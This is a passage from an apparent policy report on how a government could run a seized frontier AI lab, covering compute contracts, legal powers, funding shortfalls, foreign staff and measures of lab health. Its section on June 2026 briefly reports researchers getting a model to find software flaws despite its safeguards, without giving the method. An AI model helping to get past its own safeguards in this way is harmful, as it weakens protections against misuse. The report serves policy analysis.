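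Broadcom would have mixed interests in such a dispute. It supplies the equipment and lends Anthropic money to pay the rent. It also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The filing included a warning that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest, according to *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026). If payments on the $63 billion lease stopped, the lenders could try to seize the chips and lease them to someone else, and Broadcom would have to cover part of any loss in value. Broadcom therefore has good reason to help a new administrator keep paying, and more reason than the lenders with the first claim.

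Google owns 13.4 percent of Anthropic and Amazon owns 14.6 percent, but their shares carry no vote on general matters, so their power comes from their contracts with the company. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes Amazon's unusual right to recover $6.2 billion of old loans by paying Anthropic less for its commercial sales. The amount left to recover may be much smaller, because some of Amazon's notes turned into shares when Anthropic listed. An administrator would still want to check that amount before counting on all the money that customers pay through Amazon.

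### The SpaceX contract

SpaceX could withdraw its computing capacity without either company breaching a contract. In May it agreed to rent computers to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported. The companies later enlarged the deal to about $3.1 billion a month, with full delivery due in December. Either company can give 90 days' notice to end one agreement from January 2027 and the other from March. Anthropic could therefore lose the first block of computers by early April and the rest by the end of May.

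This capacity seems to account for a large share of what Anthropic spends. Bloomberg identified Anthropic as the unnamed customer that paid SpaceX about $5.03 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute that quarter, and it reported that $5.0 billion of this went to short-term compute, without naming the supplier. That $5.0 billion and the SpaceX payment probably cover mostly the same computers. Anthropic also said that short-term compute costs much more than comparable long-term capacity, so losing the short-term compute would remove less than half the lab's computing power.

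SpaceX has little obvious reason to be patient, since it owns a competing lab. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SpaceX told regulators it could easily redeploy the machines because of the shortage. But SpaceX had an incentive to say so, because it was arguing that its business did not substantially depend on the contract. If Bloomberg is right, Anthropic supplied more than a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, and SpaceX would have to replace that revenue.

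A price rise may be more likely than a departure. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that SpaceX could cancel and then offer the same capacity at two or three times the price. Musk replied that the clause applies to both companies and that SpaceX would lose revenue if compute became plentiful, according to *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. At double the price, Anthropic would pay an extra $9.3 billion a quarter, more than half of its third-quarter revenue.

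The same clause would help a government that didn't want to continue development. Under a freeze or maintained service, the state could give notice itself and stop paying $3.1 billion a month. The cheaper Google and Amazon contracts are harder to end.

### What a state can do about a reluctant supplier

The first tool is a Treasury guarantee to cover any payments the lab misses. This may satisfy a supplier worried about being paid, and it costs nothing as long as the lab keeps paying. In 2008 the Treasury promised up to $100 billion each to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and it later raised the limits. The two companies eventually drew a total of about $190 billion, but investors kept lending to them. A guarantee does less to persuade a supplier that has better-paying customers waiting.

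If a supplier simply didn't want to serve a seized lab, the government could use a priority-rated order. The government would give the lab a rated defense contract, and the lab would have to attach the same rating to the orders it placed to fill that contract. A cloud company would normally have about three weeks to accept or reject an order. If it accepted, the Defense Production Act would protect it from damages for breaking other customers' contracts to serve the lab first. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for Google, and up to a year in prison, which executives would take seriously.

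A priority-rated order doesn't make the compute cheaper, because the supplier can refuse a buyer who won't pay its regular price. The supplier also doesn't have to provide something it doesn't normally sell. The order must serve national defense, which the act defines broadly enough to include energy and critical infrastructure. Running Claude for the armed forces would clearly qualify, but running it for a shopping website probably wouldn't, so a state that wanted to keep the whole public service running could use the act for only part of the computing it needs.

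The orders could also slow down other American labs. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX all develop their own models, and a data center that put Anthropic's work first would have less capacity for theirs. If the government took over Anthropic to stay ahead of China, slowing the other labs could work against that aim.

The act's power to compel these orders is temporary. When the Department of War threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026, the power was due to expire on September 30, 2026, so a priority-rated order placed in December 2026 is lawful only if Congress has since renewed it. A few parts of the act are permanent, including the protection from damages, but they are little help to a state that can't place new orders. An older law, the Military Selective Service Act, lets the president place compulsory orders for the armed forces and seize the plants of companies that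 refuse. It covers articles and materials, and a court might decide that rented computing is neither.

Requisition is the last resort. The original Defense Production Act allowed the US government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953, a year after the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The government would probably need a new law to take over a cloud company's data center, and it would have to pay fair compensation.

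That compensation could cover more than rent. During the Second World War, the Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha to wash soldiers' clothes, and the company had to suspend service to its regular customers. In 1949 the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for the use of the plant and for any value the customer routes had lost. The owner of a data center with thousands of business customers could make the same kind of claim for far more money.

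Requisitioning a site also doesn't supply the people who run it. A reluctant cloud company can comply with an order and still send its less experienced engineers or make repairs slowly. Paying the company generously would probably get more useful work out of it.

### Chips that are hard to replace and machines abroad

A government can't easily replace one supplier's computers with another's. Anthropic uses Google's TPU chips, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's graphics processors. Software that runs fast on one kind often needs rewriting to run well on another, and the rewritten version may have faults that appear only at full scale. Using several kinds makes Anthropic less dependent on any one company, but it also requires engineers who know each kind, and the state would have to keep all of them.

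If SpaceX withdrew its Nvidia chips, for instance, a rated order for the same number of Google's chips might take months to replace the lost capacity. The lab could move existing models to the new chips more easily than it could move training, since it already runs Claude on several kinds of hardware. A large training run that its engineers had designed for one kind of hardware would be delayed the most.

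American orders are also much weaker abroad. Washington can give Microsoft orders about a data center in Norway, but the Norwegian government can forbid Microsoft to follow them. TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips in Taiwan, and a priority-rated order doesn't bind a factory there. TSMC bought Anthropic shares in November, so it has some interest in the lab's success, but not enough to disregard its own government.

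The Dutch intervention at Nexperia is an example of the danger. Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and electronics. It is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked a 1952 law that let him block the company's decisions, because he feared that its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production to China. A week later, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and put nearly all the shares under an independent custodian.

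The Dutch government had secured Nexperia's headquarters and European factories, but around 70 percent of the chips made in those factories went to Dongguan in China for packaging. On October 4, China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Managers there told staff that they didn't have to follow instructions from the Netherlands, and in late October the Dutch side stopped sending silicon wafers to the Chinese operations, saying they had not paid for them. Honda halted production at a factory in Mexico because it lacked parts, and other carmakers warned that they might have to do the same.

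China began to allow exports for civilian use in November, after talks between Trump and Xi Jinping, and Karremans suspended his order on November 19. But the court's measures stayed in force, the Chinese business looked for wafers elsewhere, and the company's two halves were still in dispute in February 2026.

Karremans may have kept valuable technology in Europe, so the intervention wasn't necessarily a mistake. But during the seven weeks he had legal control of Nexperia, another government could stop most of the company's finished products from reaching customers.

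An AI lab is less vulnerable to this in one respect, because it can load a copy of its model onto any suitable cluster, whereas a half-finished chip is useless without packaging. Losing a foreign data center would make the service smaller or slower without stopping it. A lab's need for new chips is closer to Nexperia's situation, because a lab that can't get them can't replace the model with a better one. Before a takeover, officials should list each part of the supply chain that is abroad and ask whether the government there would cooperate.

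### What a fall in revenue would cost

Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It spent $9.86 billion on compute and about $7.67 billion on other expenses, which left an operating loss of $0.57 billion. A takeover could reduce revenue quickly. Kahn reports that about 80 percent of revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many customers can reduce their use or stop with little or no notice. Foreign customers might leave first because they don't want to depend on the US government.

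If revenue fell by 30 percent and costs stayed the same, Anthropic would take in $11.87 billion and spend $17.53 billion a quarter, losing about $5.7 billion, or $62 million a day. By comparison, the British government was paying £1.3 million a day to keep British Steel going.

Cash costs differ somewhat from these expenses, which include a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations and $1.1 billion of share awards, neither of which used cash that quarter. But compute payments are rising fast. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026, an average of $17.7 billion a quarter. The right-hand column below treats all of that as compute and assumes that other cash costs stay at $4.6 billion.

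| Quarterly revenue | Loss at third-quarter costs | Cash shortfall with the coming year's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $0.6 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Down 30% | $5.7 billion | $10.4 billion |
| Down 60% | $10.7 billion | $15.5 billion |
| None | $17.5 billion | $22.2 billion |

If the state replaced share awards with cash to keep staff, each figure in the right-hand column would rise by at least $1.1 billion.

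Anthropic could afford this for some time. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. In November it raised $91.6 billion from its public offering and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to seven technology companies (Anthropic, 2026). Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion of this after fees. Together, that makes nearly $249 billion, minus whatever it has spent since September.

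If revenue stayed 30 percent below its third-quarter level, the $249 billion would run out in early 2030. With no revenue, it would run out in late 2028. The money would last six years if the shortfall stayed at $10.4 billion a quarter, but Anthropic's commitments keep growing. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of them by the end of 2030, so they average about $29 billion a quarter after the first year.

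These dates are rough. They are probably too early, because they assume that every conditional deal goes ahead and that managers never cut costs. A government that gave up the short-term compute could save about $5 billion a quarter at third-quarter prices, nearly enough to offset the loss from a 30 percent fall in revenue. The lab would have less compute for training, but it would also need less to serve its remaining customers.

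Revenue could fall by more than 30 percent, and some of the promised outside money might not arrive when the lab needs it. Google has agreed to provide up to another $10 billion if Anthropic asks, but it can defer funding tied to revenue targets. Amazon's further $15 billion depends on how much computing capacity the two companies have put into use. After a change of control, banks may refuse to lend on an unused $14.8 billion credit line.

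A lab with smaller reserves would run short of cash much sooner. Anthropic reached this position just after completing one of the largest share sales in history. Schneier and Sanders want a government to take over after a market crash, but by then the cash might already be gone.

### Who would pay

The first source of funding is the lab's own cash. If the state appoints an administrator and shareholders keep their shares, they bear the early losses and might sue if officials spend the money on projects that don't benefit the company. If the state buys the whole company, it has already paid for the cash in the purchase price. At the November listing price, the company would cost around $1.5 trillion, far more than the operating losses in any of these scenarios.

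Once the cash is gone, taxpayers, suppliers and customers would have to share the cost. Suppliers have some reason to accept less than they are owed under their contracts. According to Sean, the $110 billion promised to Amazon equals about 19 percent of its cloud business's order backlog in September, and losing it would hurt Amazon's share price as well as its revenue. Amazon and Google would also lose money on their stakes in Anthropic if it failed. A government could offer each of them steady payment in return for a lower minimum. If capacity were scarce, they might welcome being able to rent it to somebody else.

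Customers could pay through higher prices, but this works only while Claude is clearly better than the alternatives. If the model is aging, higher prices would drive away the customers whose payments the state needs.

The cost to taxpayers depends on the state's goal. Continued development requires new chips every year, so the state would have to honor or replace most of the commitments. Maintained service could run on the existing machines and might come close to paying for itself at first. A freeze would cost little to run but bring in little or nothing, and the state would spend most of the money getting out of contracts for computers it won't use.

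Congress would have to approve any public money. Under the Antideficiency Act, federal officials generally can't promise money that Congress hasn't provided, so a department couldn't take over $900 billion of contracts on its own. Leaving the contracts with the company avoids that problem for as long as the company can pay. To reassure suppliers beyond that point, Congress could set aside a fixed sum, as it did for the mortgage companies. On the assumptions above, a 30 percent fall in revenue lasting two years would use up roughly $130 billion. A fund of that size would let an administrator credibly promise to pay suppliers without drawing on the company's reserves.

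## Keeping foreign staff, offices and customers

A government with enough chips and money to run a frontier lab could still lock out many of the lab's researchers because they are foreign nationals. It might do so unintentionally, since ordinary rules for secret work and sensitive exports already exclude most of them. Other governments also have authority over the lab's offices abroad and many of its customers.

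### How many researchers are foreign nationals

Anthropic's prospectus warns that immigration limits could hurt its hiring but doesn't give the number of foreign staff, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026). The best figures cover broader groups. Lawfare reports that people who are not US citizens earn the majority of US doctorates in AI-related fields, and that roughly 70 percent of Silicon Valley's college-educated tech workers are foreign-born. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, found that 38 percent of leading researchers at US institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States.

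Many of these people have since become US citizens, so the share who are still foreign nationals must be lower. A reasonable guess is a third to a half of a lab's research staff.

| Status | Who usually has it | How long it lasts | Foreign under ordinary export rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student work permit (OPT) | Recent graduates of US universities | Up to three years in science and engineering | Yes |
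| H-1B visa | Specialists whom an employer sponsors | Usually six years, longer while a green card is pending | Yes |
| O-1 visa | Researchers with an exceptional record | Three years at first, then renewable | Yes |
| Green card | Permanent residents | Indefinitely | No |

Only 1.1 percent of new H-1B recipients in 2024 were in AI, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance*. But frontier labs are using the visa more than they did a year earlier. Business Today (2026) found that between one quarter of 2025 and the same quarter of 2026, Anthropic's certified applications rose from 10 to 59 and OpenAI's from 20 to 63. Some holders stay on temporary visas for most of their careers. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, cites an older estimate that an Indian with a new AI doctorate would wait around 50 years for a green card.

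The Trump administration has tried to make H-1B visas much more expensive. A judge struck down its $100,000 fee for certain applications in June 2026, and the government appealed. The administration has also proposed a separate $103,265 fee, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*. Together, the fees would equal only about 16 percent of what Anthropic spends on an average employee in a year. Officials could do more harm by delaying or refusing visas. Anthropic lists immigration measures against its staff and unfavorable treatment in security clearances among the possible responses to its political positions.

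Foreign staff can usually keep their visas, with the right paperwork, if the company or a contractor employs them. A government department generally can't hire them, because federal rules reserve most civil service jobs for citizens.

### How security rules could bar people from their own work

A security clearance is official permission to see classified information. If officials classified a training method, an employee without a clearance could no longer lawfully work on it, even if they had invented it.

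Only US citizens can get an ordinary clearance. In 2025 the government took roughly eight months on average to process a Top Secret clearance. Citizens can often get an interim clearance within weeks, but foreigners can't. The main exception is a limited access authorization, which covers one contract and goes no higher than Secret. The applicant must have a rare skill that the government urgently needs and can't find in a suitable citizen. Many AI researchers might meet that test, but officials designed the process for occasional cases rather than for half a research department.

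The United States has been more flexible in an emergency. In 1942 Enrico Fermi led the team that built the first nuclear reactor for the atomic bomb project, although he was still an Italian citizen and the United States was at war with Italy. The project also admitted the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs, relying on British vetting.

Export rules can exclude foreigners even from unclassified work. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country, and the employer may need a license. Green card holders and refugees are normally exempt. The Commerce Department can impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule first, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026.

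### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and the government heard about it.

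Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that on June 12 the company was ordered to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees, and that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company it would need a special export license, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Oninvest (2026). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

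American customers also lost access, although the order did not mention them. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore turned off both models for everyone and kept its older models running.

Anthropic knew much more about its own staff, because US employers check every new hire's right to work. It could in principle have barred foreign employees from a restricted model one by one, but Greenberg Traurig points out that internal tools and AI agents can send requests to such a model automatically, so a foreign employee might use it indirectly. In its statements, Anthropic doesn't say how many employees were affected or how it rearranged their work.

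The episode evidently confused people inside the company. NDTV, retelling a New York Times report, says executives had less than 90 minutes to remove the models and changed their explanations to staff several times. One employee asked, "Does anyone know what to believe?" Foreign staff at other labs also had reason to worry, and The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond* reported fears of a wider crackdown on foreign AI talent.

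Anthropic complied but disputed the danger. It found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one working exploit. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability normal for any model built to write secure code. Most of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government never published its own.

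Anthropic and the government settled the matter within three weeks. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington and trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On June 26 the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reports that Lutnick withdrew the license requirement, including for deemed exports, on June 30, after 18 days. Fable 5 became available again the next day. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. It also promised officials earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside government testers and a significant amount of compute for government research.

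Most customers could wait this out, because the models had been available for only three days and customers could go back to the ones they had used the week before. A takeover could affect all of a lab's models for months. To keep the service running, officials would have to exempt customers from any nationality rule or give the lab time to build the checks that Anthropic lacked.

### Google DeepMind and other offices abroad

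Google DeepMind is headquartered in London but also has many researchers in California. If the US government took control of Alphabet, DeepMind's American parent, it would also own the British subsidiary. English courts might well accept that. In 1983 Spain nationalized Rumasa, a conglomerate that owned Williams & Humbert, a sherry company registered in England. Three years later the House of Lords allowed Williams & Humbert, by then under Spanish state control, to pursue a claim for its trademarks against a company linked to the former owners.

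Owning the subsidiary would not give the US government much power over the people in it. The London staff have British contracts, and an American official can't send federal marshals to their office. The government could stop sending them new code and model weights, but they would keep what they already know. Any weights stored in Britain would also be subject to British law.

The British government could review the change of control under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lists AI as one of 17 sensitive sectors. It could then attach conditions, block the change or appoint someone to supervise the business. Under a 1980 law, it could forbid companies in Britain from obeying foreign orders that threaten British trading interests. It could also use export controls to keep technology in the country.

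If Britain used all these powers, it might keep the researchers but lose most of their computers, since Google DeepMind depends on its parent's chips and data centers. Washington would have the computers but only some of the researchers. Each government would then have part of a lab, as the Dutch and Chinese halves of Nexperia each had part of a chip company. Both therefore have a strong reason to agree on terms beforehand, perhaps with British officials vetting the London staff and the two countries sharing access to the models.

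If the British government cooperated, the London researchers could be easier to keep than those in California, because English courts enforce reasonable non-compete clauses. Google DeepMind has reportedly used these clauses to keep some departing staff away from rivals for up to a year. An unfriendly government could release the researchers from the clauses by law and offer them jobs at AISI or a new British lab.

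### How foreign customers and governments would respond

A foreign customer of a state-run lab would worry about losing the service without warning. Anthropic says that Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, is providing Claude to 50,000 of its employees across 56 countries. An order like the one in June would presumably cut nearly all of them off from any model it covered.

Privacy would be another concern. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse, and acknowledges that this policy hurts it with customers. After a takeover, a government agency might control a month of requests from foreign banks and ministries. In 2015 and 2020, the European Union's highest court struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States because of American surveillance. European regulators could raise the same objection to a lab run by the US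 government.

The reactions in 2026 are limited evidence because the order lasted such a short time. DW described policymakers around the world as puzzled by it. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Roytburg that foreign customers might shift toward homegrown models, which China has but Europe largely lacks. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that similar orders could recur and damage its standing with customers, partners and employees.

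None of this amounts to a mass departure. Investors still valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion in November, which they would hardly have done if its foreign business had collapsed. But large customers can leave quickly. Roytburg reports that by mid-June, less than four months after falling out with Anthropic, the Department of War had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models. A foreign ministry with a comparable motive could probably do the same if it had an acceptable alternative.

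Some governments might make the decision for customers. In July 2020 Britain ordered its phone companies to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, partly because it feared dependence on a supplier exposed to pressure from Beijing. Huawei has always denied that the Chinese state controls it, but an openly state-run American lab couldn't make the same denial. Close allies would probably react more mildly, perhaps by keeping the service for ordinary work and using downloaded open-weight models for essential work.

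The seizing government could reassure customers by promising 90 days' notice of any suspension, with compensation if it broke the promise. It could also let a foreign company host the model under local law, which would be more convincing but would put a copy of the weights within another government's reach.

### Choosing which foreign staff can stay

Officials could give existing foreign staff provisional permission to continue their current work while investigators check their backgrounds. Congress or the president would have to create this permission, since interim clearances are only for citizens. It would keep the lab's teams together, at the risk of giving a spy like Klaus Fuchs access for a few more months.

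Separating open work from secret work would expose less secret information. Foreign researchers could continue general training and safety research while a cleared group adapted the models for military use. The nuclear weapons laboratories have run open and secret research side by side for decades. This separation would be harder at an AI lab because both groups would depend on the same model. A cleared engineer who found a fault might be unable to describe it to the foreign colleague who could fix it.

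Limiting the team to citizens would be the simplest option to set up, but it would damage research the most. Suppose 40 percent of a lab's 200 key people are foreign nationals. Excluding them leaves 120 people on the first day, fewer than the 157 who would remain after six months of departures at 4 percent a month. If only two people can do each of 50 tasks, and nationality is unrelated to skill, there is a 16 percent chance that both people for a given task are foreign, so about eight tasks would have nobody left to do them. Losing 40 percent would also exceed the 29 percent tipping point in the earlier walkout model, so American colleagues might follow if a rival hired the whole group.

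The excluded people would take their knowledge with them, possibly to a rival country. In 1950 US officials revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist in California whom they suspected of communist ties. They kept him in the country for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the missile program. Most top Chinese AI researchers in the United States have stayed, although the Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees some signs that fewer are now coming. A ban could lead those already there to leave.

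| Arrangement | Cost in a custodial freeze | Cost in maintained service | Cost in continued development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional permission | More people near the weights than the work requires | Some risk of theft, but few gaps in the service | A spy could learn new methods before investigators finish |
| Separate open and secret work | Two sets of controls for a small staff | Two versions of the service to patch | Slower research and faults that one group can't explain to the other |
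| Citizens only | A few model experts, whom the state can partly replace | Gaps in the on-call rota and weaker support for foreign customers | Perhaps 40 percent of key researchers at once |

A citizens-only team is defensible for a freeze. For continued development, provisional permission for foreign staff, with a small secret unit, looks much better because the lab can't replace them. A lab that only maintains its service could also start with provisional permission and tighten the rules as engineers train replacements.

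The takeover order should give foreign staff permission to keep working, along with any export license they need, so that nobody is barred from work on the first day. Each person's permission should last until officials decide their case. If permissions expired after 90 days and the checks took eight months, the lab would lose its foreign staff because of a backlog.

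## Judging whether the company still works

A lab that lost a third of its researchers to a visa backlog could keep serving customers for months, and officials who watched only the service would think the takeover was going well. Officials need measures that change soon after people leave, and need to decide before the takeover what result would count as failure. The labs haven't set such a threshold for them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how AI is changing their research, but neither has proposed a level at which those figures would trigger limits.

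### Early signs and late signs

| Sign | When it appears | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Resignations among key people | Early | A bonus date or a share sale |
| Unfilled on-call shifts | Early | Holidays and illness |
| Longer time from idea to finished experiment | Early | Harder experiments or fewer chips |
| Failed or repeated training runs | Early | A bigger cluster or a new method |
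| Service outages | Late | A supplier's fault |
| Customer losses | Late | Prices or politics |
| Growing distance from rival models | Late | A rival's breakthrough |

On-call gaps are easy to miss because colleagues cover for each other. Google's *Being On-Call* says a team at one site needs at least eight engineers if two people are always on call and nobody spends more than a quarter of their time on call. A team of six can fill every shift for a while by working more, so officials should count the qualified people on each rota as well as the empty shifts. Google's *On-Call* warns that incentives and human nature matter as well as the arithmetic, and even eight engineers may be too few if several are looking for other jobs.

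For research, the lab can record how long each experiment takes from proposal to a result the team trusts. Officials should also ask how many experiments the team abandoned, because researchers could shorten the average time by dropping difficult ones.

Training runs need to be judged more carefully, because they fail often even at healthy labs. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,384 chips, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. More than 90 percent of the time was still productive, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Goodput, the share of a run's total time spent on steps that the final model keeps, is a better measure than the number of failures. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a goodput of 77 percent for a run of 21.9 days, including 1.7 days when the cluster was doing something else. It also cautions that restarting after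 a failure doesn't prove the run kept its progress.

Officials should compare a lab with its own past, because failures are more frequent on larger clusters. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) explains that doubling the number of chips halves the time between failures if each chip is as reliable as before. A log like the one in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which covers 55 days on a 504-chip cluster, would give officials a baseline if the lab started it before the takeover.

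A rise in failures can also be a good sign, because new work can cause them. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes several code failures after engineers first deployed a feature for training on long documents. If a seized lab's training runs stop failing, its staff may have stopped trying anything new.

### Measures that look healthy for too long

Headcount is the easiest number to get and one of the least useful. In a company of 5,000 with 200 key people, losing 60 of the 200 lowers the total by only 1.2 percent, and hiring 60 salespeople would hide the loss. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures for overseers. One combines the number of researchers with their seniority and the spread of their performance, which an overseer could estimate from salaries or how much compute each person gets. They also point out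 that a falling headcount can mean AI is doing more of the work.

A released model's weights don't change, so its benchmark scores hold even if everyone who trained it has left. The next model may also score well if they did most of the work on it before leaving. Chan and colleagues add that test questions leak into training data, that models quickly reach the top of the scale, and that tests don't fully capture research with unclear goals and long timescales. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

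Activity figures can improve while a lab declines. OpenAI reported that its experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, the same month that new restrictions cut chip use for its Astra models by more than half. The company also noted that its compute had grown. The measure leaves out people who run no experiments, including those who have resigned. If 100 researchers each run five experiments a month and 40 leave, the other 60 might run six each. The figure per person would rise by 20 percent while the total fell from 500 to 360.

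Asking the staff isn't a reliable way to judge whether the company still works. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey used in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because few people took part and such surveys rarely get well-calibrated answers. Employees who distrusted a state administrator would also have reason to be guarded in their answers.

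An outside inspection is more reliable and needs fairly few people. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's later investigation at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. But it lasted eleven weeks, so a government that wanted findings within three months would have to send inspectors in almost immediately.

### What public records can add

Most labs publish the share of time their services are working. Uptime Institute (2026) put the availability of Anthropic's API, the connection that other companies' software uses, at about 99.05 percent over the 90 days to late April, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. Anthropic (2026) reported 99.17 percent on its status page on June 10 and 99.46 percent by August 26. These figures varied even though nobody had taken over the company, so a change of less than half a percentage point after a takeover would mean very little.

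Reported uptime can depend more on how faults are counted than on how well the service runs. In October APIStatus.watch's *Is Claude down?* gave Claude 85.33 percent uptime over 90 days, with problems on 44 of them. The period differs from that of the other figures, but the tracker also seems to count minor faults in any Claude product, and it lists one fault on the developer platform that lasted six days. In early September OpenAI reported 99.26 percent for ChatGPT's 16 components together and 99.95 percent for conversations alone. Officials should choose the components and the counting rule before the takeover, or a new manager could raise the uptime figure by changing what counts.

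They should also run their own checks. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?* recorded a 24-minute outage in August that OpenAI acknowledged 39 minutes after users began reporting it.

Service records rarely show why something failed. Walker (2026) reported in *Widespread AI outage underway* that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down at once on September 3. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found that the companies had identified no common cause. An overseer who had just taken over one of the three companies might have blamed the takeover for its outage.

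Many outages have nothing to do with staffing. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language model services. The lab could sort its incidents into the four categories used in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025): infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. A loss of skilled people would probably show up first as slower repairs and repeated faults, so these deserve more attention than total downtime.

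An overseer can use independent model indexes to measure the lab's distance from its rivals in months. The overseer finds the date when the leading rival first matched the lab's current best score and counts the time since then. Using several indexes reduces the risk that the result depends on one familiar test. Epoch AI, for example, looks for changes in the pace of progress using four measures, including its own index and METR's estimate of the length of tasks that models can finish half the time.

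Public indexes leave out models that labs haven't released. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 times when it included more internal models. The government would know about its own lab's unreleased models but not its rivals'. The faster pace also raises the standard for good performance. If a rival progresses 1.9 times as fast as before and the seized lab keeps its old pace, the lab falls behind by nearly half a month every month, even if no staff leave.

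### An imagined company over 180 days

Suppose a government takes over a lab and 30 percent of its key people leave within 180 days. All the numbers in this list are assumptions.

- The company has 5,000 employees. Its 200 key people are 120 researchers, 50 operators who run the service, and 30 guards who protect the weights and judge alerts.
- Departures come at a steady rate and take 30 percent of each group.
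- Guarding needs two on-call rotas and the service needs five.
- The company trains ten replacement operators by day 120, but no new guards or researchers.
- Each researcher who leaves costs the lab the work of two, because close colleagues also get less done.
- The lab starts level with its best rival, which keeps a steady pace.
- After a freeze, the lab can restore 5 percent of its original research team each month.

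A **custodial freeze** has failed if anyone copies the weights without permission, or if fewer than 16 qualified guards remain, enough for two rotas at Google's minimum of eight each. If the government means to restart training, the freeze has also failed once the lab would restart more than eight months behind. This limit is the longest typical lag for downloadable models, because a freeze deliberately accepts falling somewhat behind.

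**Maintained service** requires the guards and at least 40 qualified operators. The service must also be down for no more than 2 percent of any 90-day period, a limit about twice the disruption in Anthropic's API last spring. A 30 percent fall in revenue wouldn't be a failure by itself, since a lab with Anthropic's reserves could cover the loss for years.

**Continued development.** The lab needs the guards and operators to keep developing models. This goal has failed when the lab's best model is three months behind the best rival's, because a government could then download a similar model.

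| | Day 60 | Day 120 | Day 180 | Failure threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All employees | 4,980 | 4,960 | 4,940 | None |
| Key people from the original 200 | 180 | 160 | 140 | None |
| Qualified guards | 27 | 24 | 21 | Below 16 |
| Qualified operators, with replacements | 45 | 50 | 45 | Below 40 |
| Research pace compared with day 0 | 80% | 60% | 40% | None |
| Months behind if development continues | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 3 |
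| Months behind if a frozen lab restarts | 4 | 8 | 12 | Above 8 |

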